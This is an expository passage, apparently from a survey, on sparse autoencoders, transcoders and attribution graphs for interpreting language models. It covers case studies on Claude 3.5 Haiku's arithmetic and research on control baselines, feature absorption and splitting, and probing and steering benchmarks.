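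What a network learns also depends on how many inputs are active. When Bhagat and colleagues made each input active at least 20% of the time, the network learned a different solution even with mixing. It used one neuron each for about half the inputs and approximated the other outputs with something like a constant. In Newgas's task with 100 inputs, the dense circuit began to break down when about ten were active. Some networks then produced a value of roughly 0.4 for each active member of the pair, so a later threshold has to compute the AND. In others, the first layer hardly changed from its starting values.

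None of these studies measures a language model. Language models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred and 13.8 for one in a million, so ignoring a feature completely could be heavily penalized, as it is under fourth-power loss. That may favor sharing, but the toy results cannot establish it. The main experiments also use a single hidden layer, so they leave open whether training would produce error-correcting layers.

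## How do sparse dictionaries describe a dense network's computation?

Researchers have to infer a language model's features before they can trace how it computes with them. To do this, they usually train a sparse dictionary, a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to reconstruct any one activation.

### From superposition to a wide dictionary

The usual kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder. For a layer's activations h, its latents z and its reconstruction ĥ are

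z = σ(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Row i of U is the direction along which latent i reads the activations, and column i of D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b and c are biases. In early versions, σ is a ReLU. Training minimises the average of

|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where λ sets how heavily the loss penalises active latents. The columns of D must have length one, because otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making every latent smaller and every column longer.

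This penalty pushes the dictionary toward sparse descriptions. In the earlier example with French texts and dogs, rotating the two directions by 45 degrees raises the penalty on a French text from λ to 1.41λ.

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used the superposition hypothesis to decide how wide a dictionary should be. They reasoned that if a layer stores more features than it has neurons, with few active at once, a dictionary that recovers those features must have more latents than the layer has neurons and use few of them on any input. They assumed superposition in this argument, so being able to train a wide dictionary is not evidence that superposition occurs.

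Bricken and colleagues preferred an autoencoder to more powerful methods for finding sparse descriptions because they worried that those methods could recover features the model cannot access. They expected the autoencoder's encoder to have much the same limits as the network's next layer.

Bricken and colleagues also tried to avoid superposition by training models with very sparse activations, but individual neurons remained polysemantic. They explain this using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which is present at a time. Each feature predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three. The average cross-entropy loss is then ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always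 splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is only ln 2, or 0.69. Cross-entropy can therefore favor a polysemantic neuron even when no directions overlap. They concluded that it was better to train an ordinary model and decompose it afterwards, using squared error to train the dictionary.

Later designs changed how the dictionary enforces sparsity, partly because the original penalty makes active latents too weak. If a feature has strength a and a single latent z represents it, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2, so the active latent is too small by λ/2. TopK dictionaries avoid this by keeping the k largest latents on each input and setting the rest to zero. A JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) combines a JumpReLU with a penalty that levels off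 as a latent grows, so it roughly counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths. Matryoshka dictionaries nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones so that general and specific latents can coexist.

### What the early dictionaries found

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and examined one with 4,096 latents most closely. One of its latents responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron matches this latent. 27 neurons have coefficients of at least 0.1 in its direction, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

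Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The dictionary had been trained on activations without any information about their effect on the output, so this result is evidence that the model uses the latent's direction. In a second transformer, trained from a different random starting point, one latent's activity had a correlation of 0.91 with that of the first latent. Across all latents, the median correlation with the best match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

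To measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the reconstruction. This raised the model's loss by 21% as much as setting the activations to zero would have, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. On average, each doubling of the number of latents recovered a little under a quarter of what was still missing.

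Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are actually composed of features, but thought the matches between the two models suggested that features exist beyond any individual model. Their results are good evidence that the neurons together carry many meaningful directions that no single neuron shows. They are weaker evidence for how many features there are, because the number of latents depends on the dictionary width the researchers choose.

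In 2024, Anthropic reported extracting millions of latents from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. In 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues) used a dictionary of 30 million latents to cover the neuron layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model.

### From latents to connections between them

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. To explain a computation, researchers also need to know how latents at that point produce latents at a later one, and the neurons in between make this hard to trace.

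Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where latent a means "the first number ends in 6" and latent b means "the second number ends in 9". Switching on a raises the output from 0 to 1 if b is 1, but has no effect if b is 0, so no single number describes the effect of a on the next layer. If the neuron also responds to other features, the effect depends on those too.

A transcoder gets around this problem by replacing the layer of neurons instead of describing the activations on either side of it. It receives the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

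z = σ(Ux + b)

ŷ = Dz + c

The loss is |y − ŷ|² plus a sparsity penalty. In the example, one latent could read a + b − 1 directly, so the nonlinear step happens inside the latent, and everything between that latent and the next is linear. Shi and colleagues class transcoders as functional replacements because they reconstruct a computation, not only a set of activations.

This makes the connection between two latents easy to calculate. When latent i in an earlier layer has activation zᵢ, it adds zᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is its column of D. A later latent j reads the stream along its own direction uⱼ, so the contribution it receives from latent i is

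uⱼ · (zᵢdᵢ) = zᵢ × (uⱼ · dᵢ)

The activation zᵢ depends on the input, but uⱼ · dᵢ is a fixed number, which Ameisen and colleagues call a virtual weight. If the virtual weight is 0.5, latent i contributes 1 to latent j when zᵢ is 2 and nothing when zᵢ is 0. Latent j sums these contributions and applies σ, so its activation may still be zero.

The separation is exact only for the direct route through the residual stream. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the input, and attention layers add routes whose strength varies with the input.

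A set of transcoders is a candidate for the larger sparse network that the strong hypothesis describes, with latents as its neurons and virtual weights as its connections. But only its activations are sparse. Nearly every latent has a nonzero virtual weight to every latent in later layers, and some of the largest weights, probably produced by interference, connect latents that are never active together. The circuits that researchers extract from transcoders are therefore small because they cover particular inputs, on which few latents are active.

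### Transcoders that span several layers

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears many times. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive latents that all represented Copenhagen. This may be because the residual stream tends to grow in later layers, so a model has to keep amplifying old information to keep it readable.

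Crosscoders address this repetition by sharing one set of latents across several layers. Ameisen and colleagues use a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the output of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer ℓ is the sum of Dₖₗzₖ over all layers k up to ℓ, where zₖ holds the latents of layer k and Dₖₗ holds the directions they write to layer ℓ. In the example, the cross-layer transcoder's Copenhagen latents in the first layer replaced the whole chain.

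The shorter description may be a less accurate account of the model. Ameisen and colleagues note that the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version cannot show this interaction, even if the original model relies on it. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it levels off at λ for each active latent. Seven strongly active latents add about 7λ to the penalty, while one latent that writes to seven layers adds at most λ.

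Cross-layer transcoders are also larger than per-layer ones. For a model with L layers, they have about L/2 times as many decoder weights, or roughly nine times as many for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how the latents active on one prompt contribute to the model's next token. Its nodes are the active latents, the tokens of the prompt, the possible output tokens and the transcoder's errors. The edge from latent i to latent j is i's contribution to j, which equals i's activation multiplied by the weight between them. Apart from a constant, a latent's incoming edges add up exactly to its input to σ.

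Two simplifications make this possible. The first is to hold attention fixed. An attention layer determines how strongly each position draws on earlier ones, then copies information between them. Ameisen and colleagues freeze these strengths at their values on the prompt, which makes the copying linear, and they freeze the rescaling of the residual stream in the same way. The graph then includes the information that attention moves, but not why attention moves it.

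This omission matters most when the model mainly has to find the right place in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with three options, and correctly chose "(B) 1945". The attribution graph traced the answer to a latent for tokens that follow "(B)" on the correct option, but it did not show why the model attended to that option. Further experiments found latents that appeared to mark correct answers, though the researchers could only partly reconstruct how attention used them.

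The other simplification is to treat the transcoder's errors as constants. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculate the difference between a layer's actual output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back. These constants, the error nodes, make the resulting "local replacement model" give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but they have no inputs and no interpretation. When the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not use the graph to find what had led the model to refuse.

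Without these corrections, the replacement performs much worse. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the neuron layers of an 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder of 10 million latents. They tested it on tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement's most likely token matched the original's about half the time.

Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes tenfold and edges 500-fold. For one acronym-completion prompt, the default setting left 55 nodes.

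### How much of the computation the graphs explain

The replacement score measures how much of a graph's output can be traced back to the prompt. It is based on a random walk that starts at the output and at each step moves back to one of the current node's inputs, choosing stronger edges more often. The walk ends when it reaches a prompt token or an error node, and the score is the probability that it ends at a token. A related measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come directly from errors, with more weight on influential nodes.

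Ameisen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transcoder on the 18-layer model, with 10 million latents each. The table shows the scores of the graphs they present as representative and the average number of steps from a token to the output in their path-length comparison.

| | Separate transcoder for each layer | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |
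| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |

The replacement score rose much more than the completeness score, probably because the paths became shorter. If 78% of the input at each step comes from something other than an error, the chance of getting through 3.7 steps without reaching an error is about 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. With 80% and 2.3 steps, it is about 0.60. These rough estimates are close to the measured scores, so smaller errors probably contributed little to the improvement. A higher replacement score therefore does not show that the graph is closer to the original model's computation, especially as cross-layer transcoders can shorten paths by skipping steps that the model takes.

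Interventions test the graphs more directly. Ameisen and colleagues removed latents one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how the other latents changed in the original model. These changes had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences in the graph. They also disturbed the original model and the local replacement in the same way. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

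Some of this agreement follows from the method. With attention frozen, one latent's direct effect on the next is a linear calculation that the graph and the experiment share, so the two are almost bound to agree on it. The experiment is more informative about whether the effect continues along the path to later latents and the output. The researchers also often had to set latents to negative multiples of their original values before the output changed, which suggests that the latents captured only part of each mechanism.

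Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and their graph contains a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents from another prompt, the effect continued along the path and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin.

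Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they add that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their estimate is informal, but it suggests that the neat published diagrams are not typical of the method's results. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the latents of language models.

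### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is the best case for examining individual latents because researchers can test every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded which sums activated each latent at the equals sign. They then traced the computation for 36 + 59.

The graph splits the problem into parallel paths. One path calculates the last digit, while others estimate the sum's size with low or moderate precision. The table shows typical latents on the last-digit path and the least precise path.

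| Stage | Last digit | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | Ends in 9 | Near 57 |
| Both numbers | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 | One is near 36 and the other near 60 |
| Sum | Ends in 5 | Near 92 |

The paths then meet in latents for sums that end in 95, which promote the answer "95".

Ameisen and colleagues call the latents in the middle row lookup-table latents, and they show why the model needs such a step. Before σ, a latent that reads both numbers directly receives one contribution from each, so its input has the form p(x, y) = g(x) + k(y). It follows that

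p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Suppose the latent is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which both equal 5. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The latent is therefore also active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. A latent cannot recognise a sum in general in one step, but it can recognise a particular combination, such as one number ending in 6 and another in 9. A later latent can then collect all the combinations that give the same last digit.

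The fixed weights between latents, called virtual weights, show this second step. Latents for outputs ending in 5 receive input from the latents for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and similar combinations. Virtual weights are usually hard to interpret, but most of them made sense once the researchers kept only latents that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums.

The last-digit path is the part of the computation that looks most like an exact rule. It is in effect a memorised addition table with at most 100 entries, far fewer than the 10,000 sums it is used for. The size estimates are approximate, and their latents respond to broad ranges of numbers. In principle, combining an estimate with the last digit can still give an exact answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than 5 away from the true sum identifies the right one. Here the estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away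 from 85. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 10,000 sums correctly.

Interventions suggest that the process is less tidy. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the latents for the 6 in 36, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit is still correct, and the last digit is that of 9 + 9, as though the model had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing the latents for the 9 in 59 should give 92, but the model answered 91. Suppressing the lookup latents for 6 + 9 spread the answer over a range of about five numbers, rather than just removing the last digit. Some latents fit neither path, such as one that promotes small and round numbers. The researchers describe the process as several intermediate heuristics rather than a coherent procedure that produces a single confident result. Almost no latent represents the full answer until the last few layers.

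The lookup latents are also active outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found that the latent for 6 + 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, and its last digit comes from 6 + 9. When the researchers replaced this latent with the one for 9 + 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence for a rule than success on more sums would be, because the model used the same table in a text that has no plus sign and states only one of the two numbers.

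The model's own explanation would have been a poor guide to this computation. When asked how it got 95, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, but the graph for its answer contained the same parallel paths as before.

Labelling the latents was difficult even with a complete set of inputs available. When Ameisen and colleagues worked only from examples of ordinary text, they mistook a lookup latent for 6 + 9 for one that represents any sum ending in 5. They found the mistake using the 10,000 sums, but researchers have no comparable list for a latent that responds to, say, harmful requests.

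## Are dictionary features the network's own or products of the method?

Researchers can train a sparse dictionary on any set of activations, and many of its latents will look meaningful. To find out whether these latents reflect the network or the training method, researchers need to run the same tests on controls, which are dictionaries or networks that lack the structure in question. If a control scores as well as the real dictionary, the score is not evidence for that structure.

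### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, while limiting how some of the weights could change. In one control, the decoder directions, which latents add to the reconstruction, stayed at their random starting values. In another, the encoder directions, along which latents read the activations, stayed fixed. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

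The best controls came close to fully trained dictionaries on several standard tests. In automated interpretability, one language model describes a latent from the passages that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which of 100 passages activate it. The best controls scored 0.87 on this test, compared with 0.90 for trained dictionaries. In causal editing, researchers copy latent values from one token to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", aiming to make the model place Paris in Japan but still get other facts about Paris right. The best control scored 0.73 on this test, compared with 0.72 for the trained dictionary.

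The table gives averages over three training runs for one dictionary design, BatchTopK. Probing measures how well one latent, or five together, can predict a property such as a text's language or sentiment.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
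| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single control matches the trained dictionary on every test. The control that does best on editing scores much lower than the trained dictionary on five-latent probing, while the frozen decoder does fairly well on probing but badly on editing. Across two models and three layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better than the controls in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-latent probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

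Random guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the trained dictionary is 0.22 above chance and the frozen decoder is 0.19 above it. Most of the improvement over chance is therefore available without learned decoder directions. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The frozen decoder scores 0.55, barely better than that, which suggests that editing does depend on learned directions.

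At other layers, the editing test barely distinguishes trained dictionaries from controls. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B, the trained dictionary scored only 0.51. On Llama 3 8B, the trained dictionary scored 0.53, and a control that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. Similar scores at these layers probably mean the test is too weak to detect a difference.

The control that scored 0.73 is also only partly random. Two unrelated directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any chosen feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is nearly 30 times the overlap expected by chance, and the encoder can learn freely. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a negligible chance of lying within any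 latent's permitted range, but this only rules out a close match. Their result shows that editing can work even if no latent closely matches a feature's direction, but not that learning the directions is unnecessary.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against dictionaries, which seems right. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also casts doubt on the scores. It finds that two of the metrics in SAEBench, the most widely used set of tests, are too unreliable to use, and that the others vary more from run to run than researchers had assumed.

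### Recovery when the features are known

Artificial data allow a more direct check, because researchers know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made about 20 features active on each input. They trained dictionaries with the correct numbers of total and active latents. Three of the four designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as success. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%.

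In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. TopK's advantage disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

This artificial task is unusually hard. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by 0.1, so 20 active features disturb each reading by about √20 × 0.1, or 0.45. If an encoder read every feature along its true direction, roughly 400 inactive features would read above 0.5, alongside most of the 20 active ones. So even with perfect directions, a simple encoder couldn't reliably identify the active features. The experiment shows that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss nearly every feature, but it can't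 show how many features dictionaries miss in a language model, where nobody knows the overlaps.

A dictionary can reconstruct a network's activations more accurately while recovering fewer of its features. Bal trained TopK dictionaries on a toy network that stores 22 features in eight dimensions. The dictionary with four active latents recovered every feature. The one with 13 had a reconstruction error about 34 times smaller but recovered only 11% of the features. Many combinations of 13 latents can rebuild a point in eight dimensions, so a dictionary can reconstruct accurately even if few of its latents match features.

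A latent can also match a feature's direction without responding to the feature. Bal intervened on each latent that matched one of the 22 features. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these latents never fired when their feature was present, and in a poorly trained one, 17 never did. One cause is that two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Bal follows the common practice of ignoring the sign of the cosine similarity, so one latent can count as a match for both features although it fires for only one. In some of these cases, the latent could not detect the second feature but could still steer it, because moving the activations backwards along the latent's direction strengthens that feature.

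### Tests that depend on what the model learned

Board games provide known features to look for in a trained network. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The transformers see only a list of earlier moves, but those moves determine where the pieces are. For chess, the researchers defined 768 properties, one for each kind of piece on each square. They looked for latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate that a property holds, then used those latents to reconstruct the board in new games. They scored the reconstructions with F1, which combines the share of predicted pieces that are on the board with the share of pieces on the board that the latents predict.

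Dictionaries trained on the chess model scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights. The 95% threshold probably exaggerates this gap, since a latent that is right 94% of the time gets no credit, but the gap is still far larger than any between the trained and frozen dictionaries. A transformer with random weights retains some information about its recent inputs, and Heap and colleagues, whom Korznikov and colleagues cite, found that dictionaries produce interpretable latents even for such transformers. But tracking a chessboard requires something that the network learned.

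This control changes the network but not the method, so it shows that the latents depend on what the network learned. Freezing parts of the dictionary instead tests whether the dictionary had to learn anything. Neither control shows that the chess model uses these latents to choose a move. The score also counts only properties on the researchers' list, so a latent for any other property does not raise it.

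Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, compared dictionaries with a checkable description of how GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier work had traced the circuit that produces "Mary". The answer depends on which name appears twice, which appears once and which comes first. Makelov and colleagues used labels for these facts to build a supervised dictionary, then tested how well each dictionary could edit one of the facts inside the model.

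Their test accounts for both the number of latents an edit changes and the size of the edit, because even random directions allow any edit if one changes enough of them. The sparse autoencoders found interpretable latents for the task but gave less control over the model than the supervised dictionary did. Edits needed to change fewer latents with autoencoders trained only on sentences of this kind than with ones trained on general web text. The supervised dictionary was a better sparse description of the same activations, so the autoencoders' weaker control was a failure of the method.

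### Absorption

The sparsity penalty directly causes some errors. Suppose a network stores the features "this text mentions a dog" and "this text mentions a poodle" along perpendicular unit vectors w₁ and w₂. Every text that mentions a poodle also mentions a dog, so its activation is w₁ + w₂. A text that mentions only other dogs has the activation w₁.

The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature, but there are alternatives that reconstruct the activations just as well. The dog latent can keep the direction w₁ while the poodle latent takes the direction w₂ + δw₁, where δ is between 0 and 1. On a poodle text, the dog latent then needs a strength of only 1 − δ, because

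(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

A simple encoder can produce these strengths by reading the dog latent along w₁ − δw₂ and the poodle latent along w₂. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. If p₁₁ is the share of texts that mention a poodle and p₁₀ the share that mention only other dogs, the average total of the latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

This total falls as δ rises, so the penalty favors the largest possible δ. At δ = 1, the dog latent no longer responds to poodles.

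The formula allows the poodle direction to be longer than one, which the usual training rules forbid. Rescaling it to length one raises the poodle latent's strength to √(1 + δ²), which reduces the saving but doesn't remove it. The table assumes that 2% of texts mention a poodle and 8% mention only other dogs.

| δ | Dog latent on a poodle text | Average total | Average total with directions of length one |
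|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.108 |

A penalty that counts active latents has the same result, because at δ = 1 a poodle text needs one latent instead of two. Chanin and colleagues named this failure feature absorption and found it in dictionaries for language models. According to Bal's summary of their work, changing the dictionary's size or sparsity does not solve it.

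More training may make absorption worse, because the training objective rewards it. In one comparison in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an absorption score (lower means more absorption) fell from 0.89 to 0.81 as the data budget rose from 5 million to 50 million. The share of the model's performance that the dictionary preserved rose slightly, from 97.2% to 97.7%. Another possible explanation is that poorly trained dictionaries score higher because they have not yet learned the specific latents that do the absorbing.

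Absorption can make a simple rule look complicated. Suppose a later layer responds to every dog by reading w₁. In the dictionary's terms, this rule becomes "the dog latent or the poodle latent is active", and if the dictionary absorbs 20 breeds, the rule has 21 conditions. A researcher who watched only the dog latent would miss one in five of the example's dog texts. Removing that latent would also have no effect on poodle texts, even though the network uses the dog feature there.

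### Splitting and curved features

A dictionary can also divide one feature among many latents. Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders often do this to binary features, producing latents without a clear interpretation. Splitting sometimes lowers the training loss even without superposition. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and two features at right angles, how formal a text is and how angry it is, and both can vary in strength. A dictionary with one latent per feature needs two active latents for every text that is both formal and angry, so adding latents for combinations of the two can reduce the sparsity penalty.

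Now suppose the dictionary has 1,000 latents, with directions spread evenly over the 90 degrees between formality and anger. Every activation lies within 0.045 degrees of one of them, so that latent alone can reconstruct it with a squared error below one-millionth of the activation's squared length. If the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, it is λ plus a tiny error for the large dictionary and 2λ for the correct one, so the large dictionary has the lower loss at any practical λ. A TopK encoder that allows one active latent can find the right latent by choosing the direction with the largest reading. Each latent would look like a precise concept, such as "moderately formal and very angry", although the network has only two features.

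Curved features produce a similar pattern. In 2026, Bhalla and colleagues described how dictionaries cover such a feature with latents that each respond to a short stretch of the curve. If a feature forms a circle and one latent is active at a time, ten evenly spaced latents leave about 3% of the squared length unexplained, and 100 leave about 0.03%. Adding latents makes the reconstruction more accurate and shortens the stretch each one covers, but no number of latents makes the description correct.

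Splitting is not always an error, since a network may well represent poodles separately from other dogs. Researchers could test this by gradually moving an activation from one latent's direction to another's and measuring how the output changes. A smooth change would suggest that the latents are arbitrary points along a continuous feature. If the output instead jumped between two stable values, that would suggest that the network itself distinguishes the latents, as a rule-like step would also require.

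### Different widths and training runs

If latents were the network's own units, dictionaries of different widths should largely agree on them. Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by moving latents from wide dictionaries into narrower ones. Some added information that the narrower dictionary had missed, while others were alternatives to latents it already had. The researchers also trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke many latents into more general parts. For example, it broke a latent for Einstein into latents related to scientists, Germany and fame. Narrow dictionaries therefore leave out features, and wide ones contain latents that are not basic units.

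Even dictionaries of the same width can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting values. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each shared only around 30% of them. Bricken and colleagues had found good matches between many latents from two separately trained models, but a good match for the typical latent in a small dictionary does not imply that most latents in a very large one are reproducible.

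Gerasimov and colleagues replied in 2026 that unstable latents can lie in stable subspaces. For instance, two training runs might produce pairs of latents that differ by a 45-degree rotation, as in the earlier example with French texts and dogs. The individual latents would not match, but both pairs would span the same plane. In the example with formality and anger, different runs could likewise place their 1,000 latents differently within the same two dimensions.

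This reply supports part of the claim that dictionaries find the network's structure, but not the part that attribution graphs rely on, because those graphs treat each latent as a separate node. Stability is also weak evidence that the network uses a subspace. If activations vary much more within one plane than elsewhere, any method that minimises squared error will find that plane, whether or not later layers use it.

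### Variance and computational importance

Squared error weights each direction by the activations' variance along it. Suppose that variance is 100 along one direction that no later layer uses, and 1 along another that determines the output. A dictionary that reconstructs only the first direction explains about 99% of the variance but loses everything the network uses. Reconstructing only the second would preserve the output completely, even though it explains about 1% of the variance.

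Makelov and colleagues observed a less extreme version of this, which they call feature occlusion. When two properties both mattered to the sentence task but one had a slightly larger effect on the activations, the autoencoders tended to learn only that one. They reproduced this in toy models, so it probably isn't specific to GPT-2 Small.

One remedy is to train the dictionary to preserve the network's output instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues tried this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Their dictionaries preserved more of the network's performance than ordinary ones did, with fewer latents in total and fewer active on each input. This suggests that ordinary dictionaries use many latents to represent variation that hardly affects the output. A dictionary trained only to preserve the output could reach it by a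 different calculation from the network's, so Braun and colleagues also trained a version to match the activations of later layers as well.

The variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained may also contain structure. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the original activations could predict about half of the error. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. If the error consisted only of rare features that smaller dictionaries had no latent for, larger dictionaries should have reconstructed more of these contexts accurately.

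Still, an error can be predictable even when no feature is missing. If a dictionary made every reconstruction 10% too small, its error would be one-tenth of the activation, and a linear map could predict it perfectly. Some of the error might come from such shrinkage, some from features that are active too often to suit a sparse description, and some from curved features that a few latents cannot cover. The source matters for the strong hypothesis because only shrinkage would leave the sparse description essentially complete.

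### Detecting and steering concepts

One way to judge latents is to compare them with simpler tools for the same job. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers built on latents could detect concepts better than ordinary probes on the raw activations. They found no consistent advantage with dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, or when they repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

Such comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. A concept can appear anywhere in a passage, so a classifier that uses each latent's highest activation across all the tokens has an advantage over a probe that uses only the last token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that this apparent advantage shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes combine information from all the tokens. The survey also cautions against attributing every conflict between studies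 to this difference, since the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents.

The latents' failure to consistently beat an ordinary probe is only mild evidence against them. They are calculated from the activations, so a probe with enough labelled examples has at least as much information. But if a latent matched a concept exactly, a classifier using it should need very few examples and keep working on unfamiliar text. The lack of a consistent advantage suggests that latents often don't match the concepts researchers want to detect, though the network may use different concepts.

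Steering tests whether a latent can change behaviour. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well a method can make a model include a given concept in its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better.

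Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test was unfair to dictionaries, partly because the latents had poor labels. Wu and colleagues had used existing Neuronpedia labels written by language models. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They removed rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs from each forum. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one strength for all.

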